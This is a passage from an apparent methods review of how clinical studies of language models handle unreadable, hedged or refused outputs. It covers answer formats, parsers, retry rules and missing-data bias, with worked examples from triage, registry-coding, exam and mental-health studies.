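Neither experiment tested ChatGPT Health. According to the original study's log, the service ran on GPT-5 mini with reasoning, while the critics used mostly larger models through APIs, without the product's own instructions and settings. The larger experiment also used only the reference version of each vignette, in which the patient is a white man, nobody makes a misleading remark, and there is no barrier to care. ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four emergencies in that version, so the six models' 16.7% should be compared with 25%, not 52%, and there are too few cases to distinguish 16.7% from 25%.

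The results for asthma with findings suggest that the answer format was not the cause of ChatGPT Health's failures. Under the same forced format, the six models chose the emergency room in all 12 replies, while ChatGPT Health failed to in 13 of 16. The difference could come from the model, the product's settings or the other 15 conditions. In the symptom-only asthma case, the six models mostly failed to recommend emergency care in every format. They recommended it in 4 of 12 replies to the original prompt, 2 of 12 with a letter alone, and none in free text with the patient's wording.

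The reference label for that case may be questionable. A clinician who didn't know the judges' verdicts disagreed that the asthma cases required an emergency visit, and rated the models' advice as safe in 20 of 23 sampled replies. But this was one physician's opinion on a sample weighted towards difficult cases, against that of three physicians who had worked from published guidelines and agreed closely. The audit justifies getting more opinions on the asthma cases, but not changing their label.

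The critique shows that the measured error rate changes substantially with the answer format, but not that ChatGPT Health would have sent more asthma patients to hospital if it had answered freely. The October revision acknowledges that its design can't separate format from capability.

### When the letter and the prose disagree

In the original study, the explanations mostly matched the letters. In under-triaged asthma replies quoted in the supplementary tables, the model stressed that the patient could still speak in full sentences, and it recommended "prompt" evaluation, which fits a C. In one DKA reply, however, it added that the patient should seek emergency care sooner if vomiting persisted. Reading the explanations instead of the letters would therefore probably have corrected few of the 33 errors. But the model had to give the letter and explanation in the same reply, within 150 words,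 so the explanations don't show what it would have advised without those constraints.

If a reply's explanation recommends the emergency room but its letter stands for a different option, the recorded label misstates the advice, and a person can correct it by rereading the stored reply. If the model gives different advice when asked in a different format, no parser can recover one answer from the other. The forced-letter score is then valid for a system that outputs letters, such as software that sorts a hospital's queue. Researchers who apply the score to a chat service, where patients read prose and can answer the model's questions, need evidence that the advice is the same in both formats.

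Asking for a confidence score doesn't make up for the hedging lost when a model must answer with a letter. ChatGPT Health's average confidence was 79% for correct replies and 76% for wrong ones, and Ramaswamy and colleagues found no reliable relationship between confidence and correctness when they compared replies to the same vignette. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) also required a letter, with a rationale and a confidence rating. Of the available ratings, 95.6% were "high", including those for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots under-triaged.

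Other triage studies let the model answer without choosing a letter and count replies without a clear recommendation as a separate category. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* found 2 such replies among 150 from ChatGPT-5.5 and 6 among 150 from Grok 4.1, on questions about respiratory illness. With these replies kept in the denominator, acceptable triage was 88.7% for ChatGPT-5.5 and 75.3% for Grok 4.1. Dropping them would raise the figures to 89.9% and 78.5% and narrow the gap between the models by two points. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, between 2.2% and 5.6% of each model's replies fell into this category. These shares are far below the 60% share of conditional replies in the critics' experiment, presumably because a conditional plan can still contain a main recommendation that a reader can score.

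### Smaller models and the order of the options

A companion study, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026), ran the same 60 cases on three small open-weight models. With patient-style wording, free text raised the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B from 55.0% to 71.7% but lowered that of Gemma 3 12B from 81.7% to 71.7%. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by 6.7 points, which could easily be chance.

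Multiple choice hurt the small model, Gemma 3 4B, only in combination with the standard order of the options. In all 14 cases that it got right only in free text, it had chosen B, a visit within weeks, when the correct answer was C. The team then reassigned the four descriptions to the letters in all 23 other possible orders. Gemma 3 4B's average accuracy rose to 69.8%, close to its free-text score, while the other two models lost two to three points. Shuffling the options is a useful check for any clinical study with lettered answers, since it needs no judges or clinicians.

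The judges could also mark a reply as "deferred" if it didn't commit to a single level. Both judges marked four of Gemma 3 12B's 60 free-text replies as deferred, two of Qwen's and none of Gemma 3 4B's. When they had to convert Gemma 3 12B's four deferred replies into letters, all four counted as correct, so deferral doesn't explain that model's lower score in free text.

The team also trained simple classifiers to detect emergencies from the models' internal activations. These worked almost perfectly on activations from the case text but less well at the point where the answer begins. The team interprets this as a sign that the format affects the choice of answer and not the reading of the case. The evidence for this is weak, because the answer instructions came after the case, so the models had to process the case text identically in both formats. The classifiers' performance also fell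 about as much at the start of free-text answers as at the start of letter answers.

### Text or JSON in record extraction

Outside triage, *Large Language Model Symptom Identification From Clinical Text* (McMurry, Phelan and colleagues, 2025) compared output formats for identifying 11 symptoms of respiratory infection in emergency department notes. The team tested four older models on 103 notes, using five prompts with four parsing pipelines, two for plain text and two for JSON. They then tested each model's best combination of prompt and pipeline on 202 other notes.

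A JSON pipeline was best for every model, though the best prompt varied. If the two formats were equally good and the models' results were independent, JSON would come out best for all four models about one time in 16, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive. On the test notes, GPT-4 had an F1-score of 91.4%, GPT-3.5 90.0%, Mixtral 83.5% and Llama 2 81.7%. Each pipeline combined a requested format with a way of reading it, so the advantage of JSON could come from better answers or from fewer parsing errors. Running several parsers on the same stored replies would distinguish between these explanations.

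Parser effects are easier to recognise in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026), which measured how often models returned nothing but the requested JSON. Mistral always did, while the DeepSeek and Phi models consistently added a code fence. A parser that removed the fences might eliminate this difference. The October critique of the triage study also reports that, in its own side experiment, an early parser couldn't handle markdown, the symbols that chat programs turn into bold type and headings, and recorded some replies as more urgent than they were. An unreadable label should have produced an undefined output, so the parser was probably picking up a category from elsewhere in the reply. No retry rule would have caught this, because every affected case appeared to have a label.

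*Uncertainty-Aware Structured Data Extraction from Full CMR Reports via Distilled LLMs* (2026) found that GPT-OSS-20B sometimes failed on heart MRI reports even with an enforced JSON structure, because it kept reasoning in a loop until it ran out of tokens. Such a failure loses every measurement in the report.

### Yes, no and not documented

The list of allowed labels can matter more than the format. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema*, Murin (2026) extracted 17 yes-or-no facts from hospital discharge summaries, such as whether the patient had shock or cognitive impairment. A third label, "not documented", covered summaries that didn't mention the fact. Murin used three prompts to request the same labels in different styles: continuous prose, quotations first, and a questionnaire. All runs used temperature 0.

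Murin had no human labels and measured only how well the prompts agreed with one another, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The median was 0.69 for GPT-5.4 nano and 0.68 for the full GPT-5.4. When Murin merged "no" with "not documented" in the stored results, the medians rose to 0.81 and 0.91. In a larger set of 6,500 summaries, merging the two answers removed 68.6% of the 24,523 disagreements, and only 1.9% were between "yes" and "no".

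The parser can't have caused this improvement, because Murin relabelled the same stored outputs. The parser could still have affected the kappa values themselves, since Murin excluded every record that failed validation. If the excluded records were mostly difficult summaries, agreement between the prompts would be lower on the full set.

Each record included a main reason for admission, which the model chose from 47 categories. A different prompt changed GPT-5.4's choice in about one in eight summaries, while switching between the two models under the same prompt changed it in nearly half of them. A retry rule that sends failed cases to another model is therefore likely to change more labels than one that rewords the prompt.

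Whether to merge "no" and "not documented" depends on the research question. Researchers who want to identify notes that document self-injury can merge the two, which will make the labels more consistent. But the labels need to stay separate if the question is whether clinicians checked for self-injury, because a denial in the note suggests that someone asked, while a note that doesn't mention self-injury leaves it unclear whether anyone asked.

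## Which models and cases produce undefined outputs

Dropping or retrying undefined outputs does little harm if they are very rare, or if failures are unrelated to whether the model's label would have been right. If 1% of outputs are undefined, no way of handling them can change the overall accuracy by more than one percentage point. For sensitivity, the relevant percentage is that among patients who have the condition. How often outputs are undefined, and whether failures are related to correctness, depend on the model, the prompt and the notes.

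### Three kinds of missing data

Statisticians distinguish three kinds of missing data. In a classification study, the missing value is the label the model would have given if its reply had been readable.

- Data are missing completely at random when every case has the same chance of failing. A server that crashes halfway through a shuffled batch of notes produces this pattern. Dropping the lost notes makes the sample smaller but doesn't bias the accuracy.
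- Data are missing at random when the chance of failing depends only on things the study has recorded. Long notes might time out more often, for example, but among notes of the same length the failures would be unrelated to the label. Dropping them leaves too few long notes in the results, which researchers can correct by giving more weight to the long notes that remain.
- Data are missing not at random when the chance of failing depends on the missing label itself, or on something unrecorded that is related to it. A strict parser that rejects explanations has this effect if the model mostly explains its negative answers, as in the earlier paperclip example.

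The same failures can be missing at random or missing not at random, depending on what the researchers recorded. Among the thousand hypothetical patients, only ambiguous notes produced undefined outputs. If someone had graded every note as clear or ambiguous beforehand, the data would be missing at random. Weighting the model's accuracy on clear notes (95%) and ambiguous notes (55%) by the number of patients in each group would then give 87.0%, the same as unlimited retries, without new queries. If nobody had graded the notes, the data would be missing not at random. Dropping the failures would then give 91.4%, and the researchers could not detect the bias from the data.

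Researchers can rule out the first category by comparing failure rates across recorded features, such as note length or hospital department. They can't rule out the third this way, because it involves information they don't have. But an undefined output usually leaves more evidence than a missed appointment does, because the reply still exists. Reading fifty of these replies will usually show whether the model left out a bracket or didn't settle on a label.

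### Differences between models and prompts

The choice of model can greatly change the failure rate. *A Multimodal Large Language Model as an End-to-End Classifier of Thyroid Nodule* (Sng, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on ultrasound images of 192 thyroid nodules: OpenAI's o3, the open-source LLaVA, and LLaVA-Med, a version of LLaVA further trained on biomedical images. Each reply had to score five features of the nodule, and the scores determined a cancer risk level from 1 to 5. A reply with a missing or non-numeric score was invalid.

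| Model | Valid replies (of 2,304) | Accuracy on risk level |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2,273 (98.6%) | 56% |
| LLaVA | 2,108 (91.5%) | 36% |
| LLaVA-Med | 1,729 (75.0%) | 35% |

Of the 6,912 replies, 6,110 were valid. Most of the others contained a statement such as "I am unable to view the image itself". A few gave letters instead of numbers or cited a grading scale that doesn't exist. A second prompt with a fixed output format raised the share of valid replies only from 87.6% to 89.2%, which makes sense if the main problem was the image. A retry that required numbers might have produced some, but they would be hard to trust because the model had just failed to read the scan.

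LLaVA-Med failed three times as often as LLaVA but was more accurate on all five features, so a high failure rate doesn't always mean poor labels. Sng and colleagues counted invalid replies as wrong, but they queried each model three times and counted the answer as accurate if any reply matched the expert's. A failed reply therefore didn't lower measured accuracy when another was right. This rule is lenient for every model, since three random picks from five risk levels would include the right one 49% of the time.

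Older results on mental health show that the rate of invalid replies depends heavily on the prompt and the parser. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Mental Illnesses*, Hanafi, Saad and colleagues (2024) asked 33 models whether the writers of social media posts showed signs of depression, stress or suicide risk. GPT-4 gave invalid replies 0.02% of the time, compared with 19.7% for Mistral Large and 33.5% for the small Gemma 2B. Claude 3 Opus failed more often than the much cheaper Claude 3 Haiku.

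Some of these failures came from the researchers' settings. Their parser rejected any reply that contained both "yes" and "no", as long explanations often did, so they cut every reply off after two tokens. The parser could then read a reply that began "Yes, because", but a reply that gave its reasons first was cut off before it reached an answer. Mistral Large and Claude 3 Opus both tended to explain their answers.

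Hanafi and colleagues also tested four versions of a prompt that asked for the severity of depression in 1,000 posts. Each version kept the changes made in the one before. The table shows the number of invalid replies:

| Model | Original prompt | Severity scale as a numbered list | Guidance for unclear posts | "Answer only" repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 137 | 117 | 57 | 7 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70 | 22 | 18 | 4 |
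| Mistral Medium | 38 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 23 | 22 | 17 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 55 | 0 | 0 |

The best prompt nearly eliminated the failures without any retries. However, its guidance for unclear posts was similar to a rule in the team's yes-or-no prompts to choose the most probable label. Mistral Medium's failures fell from 39 to 3 when this guidance was added, so most of them were probably hedges. Those posts now had a severity score and nothing to mark them as unclear.

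In a follow-up study, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Mental Illnesses in Arabic*, Zahran, Fouda and colleagues (2025) assessed the readability of outputs separately from their accuracy. They gave eight models two prompts with nearly the same content. One was loosely written and told the model to act as a psychologist, and the other set out the task under headings. Most failures occurred when the model had to pick from a list of disorders. On those tasks, the structured prompt raised balanced accuracy, the average of the sensitivities for each class, by 14.5 points. On yes-or-no questions, it made less than a point of difference.

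When Zahran and colleagues compared only the cases where both prompts had produced a readable reply, the structured prompt's gain disappeared and the loosely written prompt was 1.6 points ahead. The structured prompt had made the models' replies easier to read but had not made the models better at telling disorders apart. Adding worked examples to the structured prompt kept the failure rate at 10% or less for every combination of model and dataset except one, where it was 16%.

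The language of the text also mattered. Jais 13B, a model built for Arabic, failed to follow even the structured prompt on the lists of disorders when the Arabic posts had been translated into English. For the same reason, a clinic that serves patients in two languages could lose cases from one language group more often than from the other.

### Model size and difficult cases

Small models tend to fail more often. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, seven models judged whether answers to 250 reasoning questions were correct, ten times each under three prompts. The smallest, Gemma 3 1B, gave no readable verdict in 23% of its ratings, and these made up more than half of all the failures in the study. One prompt caused particular trouble because it also asked for a difficulty rating from 1 to 5. The researchers excluded items with fewer than three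 readable ratings, which left only 131 of Gemma's 250 items under this prompt.

The researchers tried counting the unreadable ratings as positive, counting them as negative, and dropping them. The choice changed the sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates by up to 0.061, but by much less for most models.

Repeated ratings of the same item also agreed far more often than independent ratings would. On the 150 items split almost evenly between right and wrong answers, ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. The models evidently kept getting the same items wrong, so asking again and taking a majority vote would correct few of their mistakes.

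A much wider comparison comes from Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, who ran 36 open-weight models on 15 tasks. The prompt told each model to end with "Final answer:" and its answer. The table shows the percentage of replies in which the parser found no answer, for a selection of models on three of the tasks:

| Model | School science | Graduate-level science | Competition mathematics |
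|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 98.4 | 97.8 | 68.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.0 | 7.8 | 6.3 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.0 | 0.9 | 3.2 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.0 | 51.1 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3 | 25.2 | 18.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.0 | 7.4 | 92.1 |

Both science tests are multiple choice and used the same instruction. OLMo 3 32B followed it every time on the easy questions but only half the time on the hard ones. The most likely reason is that the researchers cut off every reply at 2,048 tokens, and hard questions lead to longer reasoning. A clinical study could have the same problem if complicated notes lead to longer replies. Its undefined outputs would then come mostly from the patients who are hardest to classify, and a pilot on simple notes would not reveal the problem.

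Many of the unreadable replies contained correct answers. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also used a large model to grade every reply against the reference answer, regardless of format, and its grades matched human ones 97.5% of the time. By these grades, about 44% of OLMo's unreadable replies on graduate-level science were correct, as were about 78% of Llama 3 70B's on mathematics. Llama 3 70B therefore mostly solved the mathematics problems but didn't end its replies as instructed, and strict parsing lowered its accuracy on them by 73 percentage points.

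### Failures that differ between conditions

A difference in failure rates between two experimental conditions can look like an effect or hide one. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether a model's earlier answers influence its next one. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about code, forum comments and meals. Each question came either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier questions whose answers were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly mixed. Of the 84,088 replies, 5,965 (7.09%) had no readable answer.

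| Condition | Unreadable replies |
|---|---|
| Fresh conversation | 9.71% |
| After mostly "yes" answers | 7.38% |
| After evenly mixed answers | 6.96% |
| After mostly "no" answers | 6.29% |

Models probably fail less often later in a conversation because they copy the short answers already there, much as worked examples helped in the Arabic study. The gap of up to 3.4 points is large for this experiment, because earlier answers shifted the share of "no" replies by only about five points on average. Temkit's main estimate, a standardised effect of 0.17, could range from about 0.03 to 0.32 under extreme assumptions about the missing answers.

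Qwen3 30B and Claude Opus 4.6 accounted for two-thirds of the failures. Their replies were unreadable 28.4% and 22.3% of the time, respectively, while DeepSeek V4 Flash gave 4 unreadable replies out of 8,190. Qwen and Opus both wrote conditional answers such as "This depends on...". Opus failed about equally often in every condition, and leaving it out didn't change the main estimate.

A low failure rate can also mean that the parser is mislabeling replies. Temkit's first version had more patterns for "no" than for "yes" and checked for "no" first, so it recorded many hedged replies as "no". A corrected version changed 1,643 of these labels to "yes" and 366 to undefined. No retry rule would have caught these errors, because the replies already had a valid label.

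### Sensitive content

Refusals are the clearest case of failures that depend on what a note says. Hanafi and colleagues suspected that safety training explained the poor results of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, the largest of which, with 405 billion parameters, gave invalid replies 9.0% of the time. Their accuracy figures for that model support the suspicion:

| Posts about | "Is the poster...?" | "Label the writer as..." | "Does the writer exhibit clear symptoms of...?" |
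|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | 61.1% | 58.8% | 61.3% |
| Depression | 67.1% | 24.6% | 53.4% |
| Suicidal thoughts or depression | 40.8% | 2.2% | 11.0% |

An accuracy of 2.2% is far worse than guessing on a question with two possible answers, so almost all of those replies must have been unreadable. The model could follow a format and handle the subject, since it had the highest score on multiple-choice psychiatry questions (91.2%). It also had little trouble with posts about stress. The stress and depression posts apparently come from the same Reddit collection, so the word "depressed" in the question may have triggered the failures more than the posts did. Accuracy partly recovered when the prompt asked about symptoms instead of telling the model to label a person.

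A study with this pattern would lose the posts about suicide first, and those are the ones a suicide-risk screen most needs to classify.

These figures are for one model from 2024 and shouldn't be used to predict refusals from current ones, or to estimate how often a model or a provider's filter would block notes on sexual violence, abuse or drug use, which contain different trigger words. Mukherjee and colleagues had already found filters blocking ordinary hospital notes by mistake. A team working with sensitive records should therefore count refusals separately by topic and by patient group. If a filter often blocked notes on sexual violence, and most of those notes were about women, the study would lose more women than men even though the filter took no account of sex.

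### What newer models still get wrong

Good models, such as DeepSeek V4 Flash and the larger ones that Cook and Song tested, now rarely make format errors when the answer is a single word. More complex formats still cause failures, but a tolerant parser or an error message fixes most of them, as in Verma's study.

Hedges, refusals, replies cut off by the token limit and inputs the model can't read are harder to eliminate, and they depend on the case much more than a stray code fence does. A more capable model may even hedge more, as Opus 4.6 did, though Temkit's prompt was little more than the question and a stricter one would have produced fewer hedges. If a team switches to a better model and its failure rate drops from 10% to 1%, the harmless failures probably disappeared first. The remaining 1% deserves a closer look, even though it can't change overall accuracy by much.

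### When the record doesn't contain the answer

Some of Opus's conditional answers may have been reasonable. Temkit had five people sort the questions into clearly positive, ambiguous and clearly negative, and all five agreed on only 41% of them. They agreed least about code, where the models had to decide whether a snippet was ready for production. Readiness often depends on things the snippet doesn't show.

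Clinical notes can also lack the information needed for a classification. If the paperclip note didn't say whether the scratches were deliberate, "insufficient information" would describe it accurately, and a retry that allowed only Yes or No would replace that answer with a guess. The reference standard determines whether the guess raises or lowers the measured accuracy.

Suppose that 80 of 100 notes contain the answer and 20 don't. The model labels 76 of the 80 correctly. It abstains on 16 of the other 20 and guesses on 4, and its guesses are right half the time. The researchers can either count the abstentions as they stand or retry until each one becomes a Yes or No:

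| Reference standard | Abstentions kept | Abstentions retried |
|---|---|---|
| Experts read the note and may choose "insufficient information" | 92% | 76% |
| Clinicians interview the patient and always record Yes or No | 78% | 86% |

With the experts' labels, the retries turn 16 correct answers into errors. With the interviews, they correct 8 of 16 errors. The retries give the model no new information about these patients in either case. The 86% would be especially misleading because it includes 10 correct labels that came from guessing.

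Public test sets often leave out unclear cases. Annotators of the stress posts used in both mental health studies could choose "Can't Tell", and the dataset's creators discarded posts with that label or with low agreement. An abstention on a remaining post is therefore usually a mistake. A hospital can't discard its unclear notes, so it should expect more abstentions than in these benchmarks, and more of them will be correct.

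## What published clinical studies did, and what they reported

Clinical researchers have variously counted undefined outputs as errors, excluded them, replaced them with fixed values, or re-prompted the model. In one of the earliest and best-known studies, whether ChatGPT appeared to pass a medical exam depended on how these outputs were handled.

### ChatGPT and the licensing exam

Doctors must pass the three-step US Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) to practise in the United States. In *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE*, Kung and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT public sample questions in three formats. They called a reply indeterminate if it matched none of the answer options or said that there was too little information to answer. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy with these replies dropped, followed by the accuracy with them counted as not correct.

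| Format | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | 75.0% / 45.4% | 61.5% / 54.1% | 68.8% / 61.5% |
| Multiple choice | 55.8% / 36.1% | 59.1% / 56.9% | 61.3% / 55.7% |
| Multiple choice with justification | 64.5% / 41.2% | 52.4% / 49.5% | 65.2% / 59.8% |

Kung and colleagues put the pass mark at about 60% and concluded that ChatGPT performed at or near it on all three steps. Six of the nine results are above 60% when indeterminate replies are dropped, but only one is when those replies are counted.

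An exam candidate gets no credit for an unanswered question, so a claim about passing should use the lower figures. They support the word "near" for Steps 2 and 3, but on Step 1 all three of them are below 50%. Readers can see this only because the paper reports both sets.

A retry rule would have produced a third set of accuracy figures. ChatGPT gave a definite answer to about 60% of the open Step 1 questions (45.4 / 75.0). If retries had produced answers to all the others, ChatGPT would have reached the pass mark by getting 37% of them right. Random picks from five options would have raised the score from 45% to about 53%.

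### Five later studies

Studies differed in how they handled unusable outputs. *Large language models for cancer registry abstraction* (Fuchs, Satusky and colleagues, 2026) had models fill in fields of a hospital's cancer registry and counted unusable values as wrong. *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification* (Windisch, Koechli and colleagues, 2026) had models sort cancer trials into successes and failures, and left unreadable replies out of the scores. *SemioLLM* (Dani, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) had models estimate where in the brain a patient's seizures began, and replaced missing estimates with zero.

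The other two studies re-prompted the models after undefined or unparsable outputs. *Bias Detection in Emergency Psychiatry* (Valentine, Lepow and colleagues, 2026) measured negative language in clinical notes. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could judge the quality of clinical trials.

| Study | Cases | Rule | Failures | Likely effect |
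|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs and colleagues | 5,939 patients, 8 variables | Correct a few formats, then count as wrong | Up to about 1 in 4 tool calls | Lower accuracy, mainly for models that leave blanks |
| Windisch and colleagues | 250 trials, 5 conditions | Drop | 0–2.8% of replies | Slightly higher scores |
| Dani and colleagues | 1,269 seizure descriptions | Set the likelihood to 0% | Not given with the rule | Unclear for accuracy; higher apparent confidence |
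| Valentine and colleagues | Notes of 29,005 patients | Re-read, re-prompt or discard, by kind | Under 1% of sentences | Very small on average |
| Huang and colleagues | 626 assessments | Retry, then drop | 0–11.5% left after retries | Probably higher scores for models with many failures |

### Blank fields in a cancer registry

Cancer registrars read patients' records and code them into standard variables, which can take hours for each patient. Fuchs and colleagues asked five models for eight of these variables, including tumour stage, the number of lymph nodes examined and the date of diagnosis. The reference standard was the hospital's registry, which certified specialists had coded by hand.

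Before scoring, the team's software corrected three common errors: wrong separators in dates, a missing full stop in the code for the tumour site, and a code's exact definition given in place of the code. Any other value that wasn't on the allowed list, including a partial definition, counted as wrong. These corrections change only the form of an answer, so they are unlikely to make a model's judgement look better than it was.

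The effect of the rule depended on the kind of invalid reply a model gave. LLaMA 3.1 8B and Gemma 12B gave the most invalid replies, mostly variations on the codes and their definitions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's two open-weight GPT-OSS models followed the code lists well. Their most common invalid reply was a blank, often with an explanation that the reports contained too little information. The team had the impression that LLaMA and Gemma were more likely to guess.

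Counting blank answers as errors, the same as wrong guesses, favours models that guess, because some guesses are right. The three better models still scored higher, and their real advantage may be larger than the difference in scores.

A blank should count as an error only if the answer was in the reports the model received. Fuchs and colleagues chose patients who were diagnosed and received their first course of treatment within one health system, so the full records should have contained the answers. But the models received only five types of report from a limited period around the diagnosis, about 304,000 of 1.7 million reports, so some answers may have been in the reports left out.

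A strict rule for dates can discard useful information. When the models couldn't establish an exact date, the better ones typically gave the month or year, and the paper describes these replies among the invalid ones. But the study also tested whether dates were accurate within 30 days, and a correct month should arguably pass that test, because two dates in the same month are never more than 30 days apart. The best models scored about 55% for exact dates and 85% within 30 days, and the second figure might have been higher if a correct month had counted.

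All the models were supposed to return their answers through a tool call, a structured request that software can read directly. GPT-OSS-120b failed roughly one in four of these calls and GPT-OSS-20b about one in twelve, while the other models failed only a handful each. The service running the GPT-OSS models probably caused their failures, because GPT-OSS-20b output a hidden instruction that included the words "you have no access to tools". To finish the experiment, the team changed GPT-OSS-120b's prompt so that the model ended an ordinary text reply with a JSON object, which a program then extracted.

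Changing the prompt was a sensible response to a fault unrelated to the patients, but it complicates the comparison between the two GPT-OSS models because they answered in different formats. The smaller model had the higher F1-score on two variables, primary tumour site and lymph nodes examined, and the difference in format may have contributed. It is also unclear from the paper whether the new prompt replaced the old one for every patient or only for the failed calls.

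Each score covers only patients for whom every model's query succeeded, so a record too long for one model excluded that patient from all five models' scores. This compares the models on the same patients, but it probably leaves out some of the most complicated cases. If failed tool calls also counted as unsuccessful queries, GPT-OSS-20b's failures could have excluded more patients.

### A few invalid replies among 250 trials

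Windisch and colleagues asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 whether cancer trials had met their primary endpoint, the main outcome a trial is designed to measure. The reply had to be the single word POSITIVE or NEGATIVE. The parser removed surrounding spaces and rejected anything other than an exact match, so "Positive" or a full sentence would have been invalid. The F1-scores cover only valid replies.

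The team tested whether the models' answers came from the text or from memorized trials by giving them five kinds of input: the title and abstract, the title alone, the article's identifier alone, an abstract with the result reversed, and the reversed abstract with the original identifier. At least 97.2% of replies were valid in every condition.

Gemini gave two invalid replies when it had the full abstract, seven when it had only the identifier, and six when the result was reversed. An identifier gives almost no information about whether a trial succeeded, so an invalid reply might have been the most honest one available. Still, seven replies out of 250 can change accuracy by at most 2.8 percentage points, which is well within the uncertainty of Gemini's 63% accuracy with only the identifier (95% interval 57% to 69%).

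A few invalid replies matter more when two models have similar scores. On the reversed abstracts, Gemini had an F1-score of 0.98 and Claude 0.96, but Gemini gave six invalid replies and Claude two. If those replies counted as errors, both models would be right on roughly 95% to 96% of the trials, and most of Gemini's lead would disappear.

### Retrying, then dropping what remains

Huang and colleagues studied risk-of-bias assessment, in which experts judge whether flaws in a clinical trial could have distorted its results. An assessor answers 22 detailed questions, uses fixed rules to turn the answers into a risk level for each of five areas, and combines these into an overall level. Their benchmark measures whether a model's conclusions follow from its own earlier answers. An assessment is fully consistent only if every step follows from the earlier ones.

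Each reply had to be valid JSON with only the allowed answer codes. If it wasn't, the software put the case in an error queue and retried it. Each model's score excluded cases that never produced a usable reply. The complete set had 626 assessments. The last column below shows the published results recalculated with the missing cases counted as failures.

| Model | Usable assessments | Fully consistent, usable cases | Fully consistent, all 626 |
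|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 554 | 45.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 625 | 38.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 618 | 29.9% | 29.6% |
| GPT 5.1 | 626 | 23.8% | 23.8% |
| Baichuan M3 | 570 | 11.6% | 10.5% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score and the most missing assessments, at 72. Counting these as failures cuts its lead over Gemini 3 Flash from 6.7 points to 1.6, while counting them all as fully consistent would give it a score of 51.4%. The paper's ranking therefore depends partly on unscorable assessments.

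Dropping these cases does suit Huang and colleagues' main argument, which is that some models' near-zero scores came from faulty reasoning and not from broken JSON. Llama 3.3 70B is convincing evidence for this, because it had usable output for all 626 assessments and still scored 0%.

The models ran at temperature 0, where an identical retry will usually repeat the failure. This may be why so many of Gemini's cases remained unusable. The paper describes the error queue but doesn't report a retry cap or whether the second request differed from the first, so readers can't tell whether including an error message in the retry might have recovered these cases.

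### A different response for each kind of failure

Valentine and colleagues used a more carefully divided retry rule. They studied whether patients whose emergency psychiatric notes contained more negative language were more likely to be diagnosed with schizophrenia. Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, labelled each sentence of a note as negative, neutral or positive from the patient's point of view. The team calculated each patient's share of negative sentences.

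Fewer than 1% of sentences had no label after the first query. The team sorted these failures into five kinds:

| Kind of failure | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable text | The model couldn't judge an incomplete sentence | Discard the sentence |
| Label in the wrong format | "neutral, explanation: …" | Search the reply for a label |
| Two labels | "neutral-negative" | Query again with a stricter prompt |
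| No label | The reply only repeated the sentence | Query again with a stricter prompt |
| Refusal | The sentence described a sexual assault | Query again with a stricter prompt |

About 60% of the failures were of the first kind. Sentences that still had no label after these steps counted toward the patient's total, which slightly lowered the share of negative sentences.

Much of this is good practice. The team re-read replies before sending new queries and changed the prompt for the retries. At a temperature of 0.001, resending the same prompt would probably produce nearly the same reply.

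The retries are harder to defend where the first reply may have been accurate. "Neutral-negative" could be a fair description of a borderline sentence, and demanding one label forces the model to choose between the two. The model also refused to label some sentences with explicit content. Those about sexual assault may be more common in the notes of patients with trauma-related diagnoses, one of the study's comparison groups.

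However, at most about 0.4% of sentences could have been retried, which is too few to undermine the main result. The averages for patients with schizophrenia imply notes of roughly 28 sentences, so if the retried sentences were evenly spread, at most about one patient in nine would have had one. Changing one label would move that patient's share of negative sentences by less than 4 percentage points, while the standard deviation among these patients was 14 points.

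The team also compared the number of unlabelled sentences per patient across racial and ethnic groups, a useful check in a study of bias. A comparison by diagnosis would have tested the concern about trauma. The accuracy of the retried labels is unknown. Two of the researchers checked 30 sentences for each label, but a sample of 90 sentences would contain, on average, fewer than one retried sentence.

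Valentine and colleagues describe their repeat queries in one sentence, without giving a retry limit or the number of sentences they queried again. The Singapore referral study is equally brief about rerunning "unclear" results. Neither description shows whether the researchers retried once or until they got a label.

### Zero as a fallback value

*SemioLLM* tested eight older models on descriptions of seizures, such as repeated lip-smacking or sudden arm movements. Each model gave a percentage for each of seven brain regions, and the region with the highest percentage became its prediction. The correct region was the one whose surgical removal had left the patient free of seizures for at least a year. Dani and colleagues replaced any missing, non-numeric or ambiguous percentage with 0%.

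Recording a missing answer as zero treats it as if the model had ruled that region out. This can make the prediction wrong if the missing region was the correct one. It can also make the model look more certain, because the study's confidence score is higher when the percentages are concentrated in fewer regions.

A reply with no readable percentages would have seven zeros and no highest value. Many programs break such a tie by taking the first item in the list. The first item in the paper's list is the temporal lobe, where seizures of this type most often begin. If the software worked this way, a model that never gave readable percentages would get an F1-score near 38.2%, the score of a baseline that always picks the most common region.

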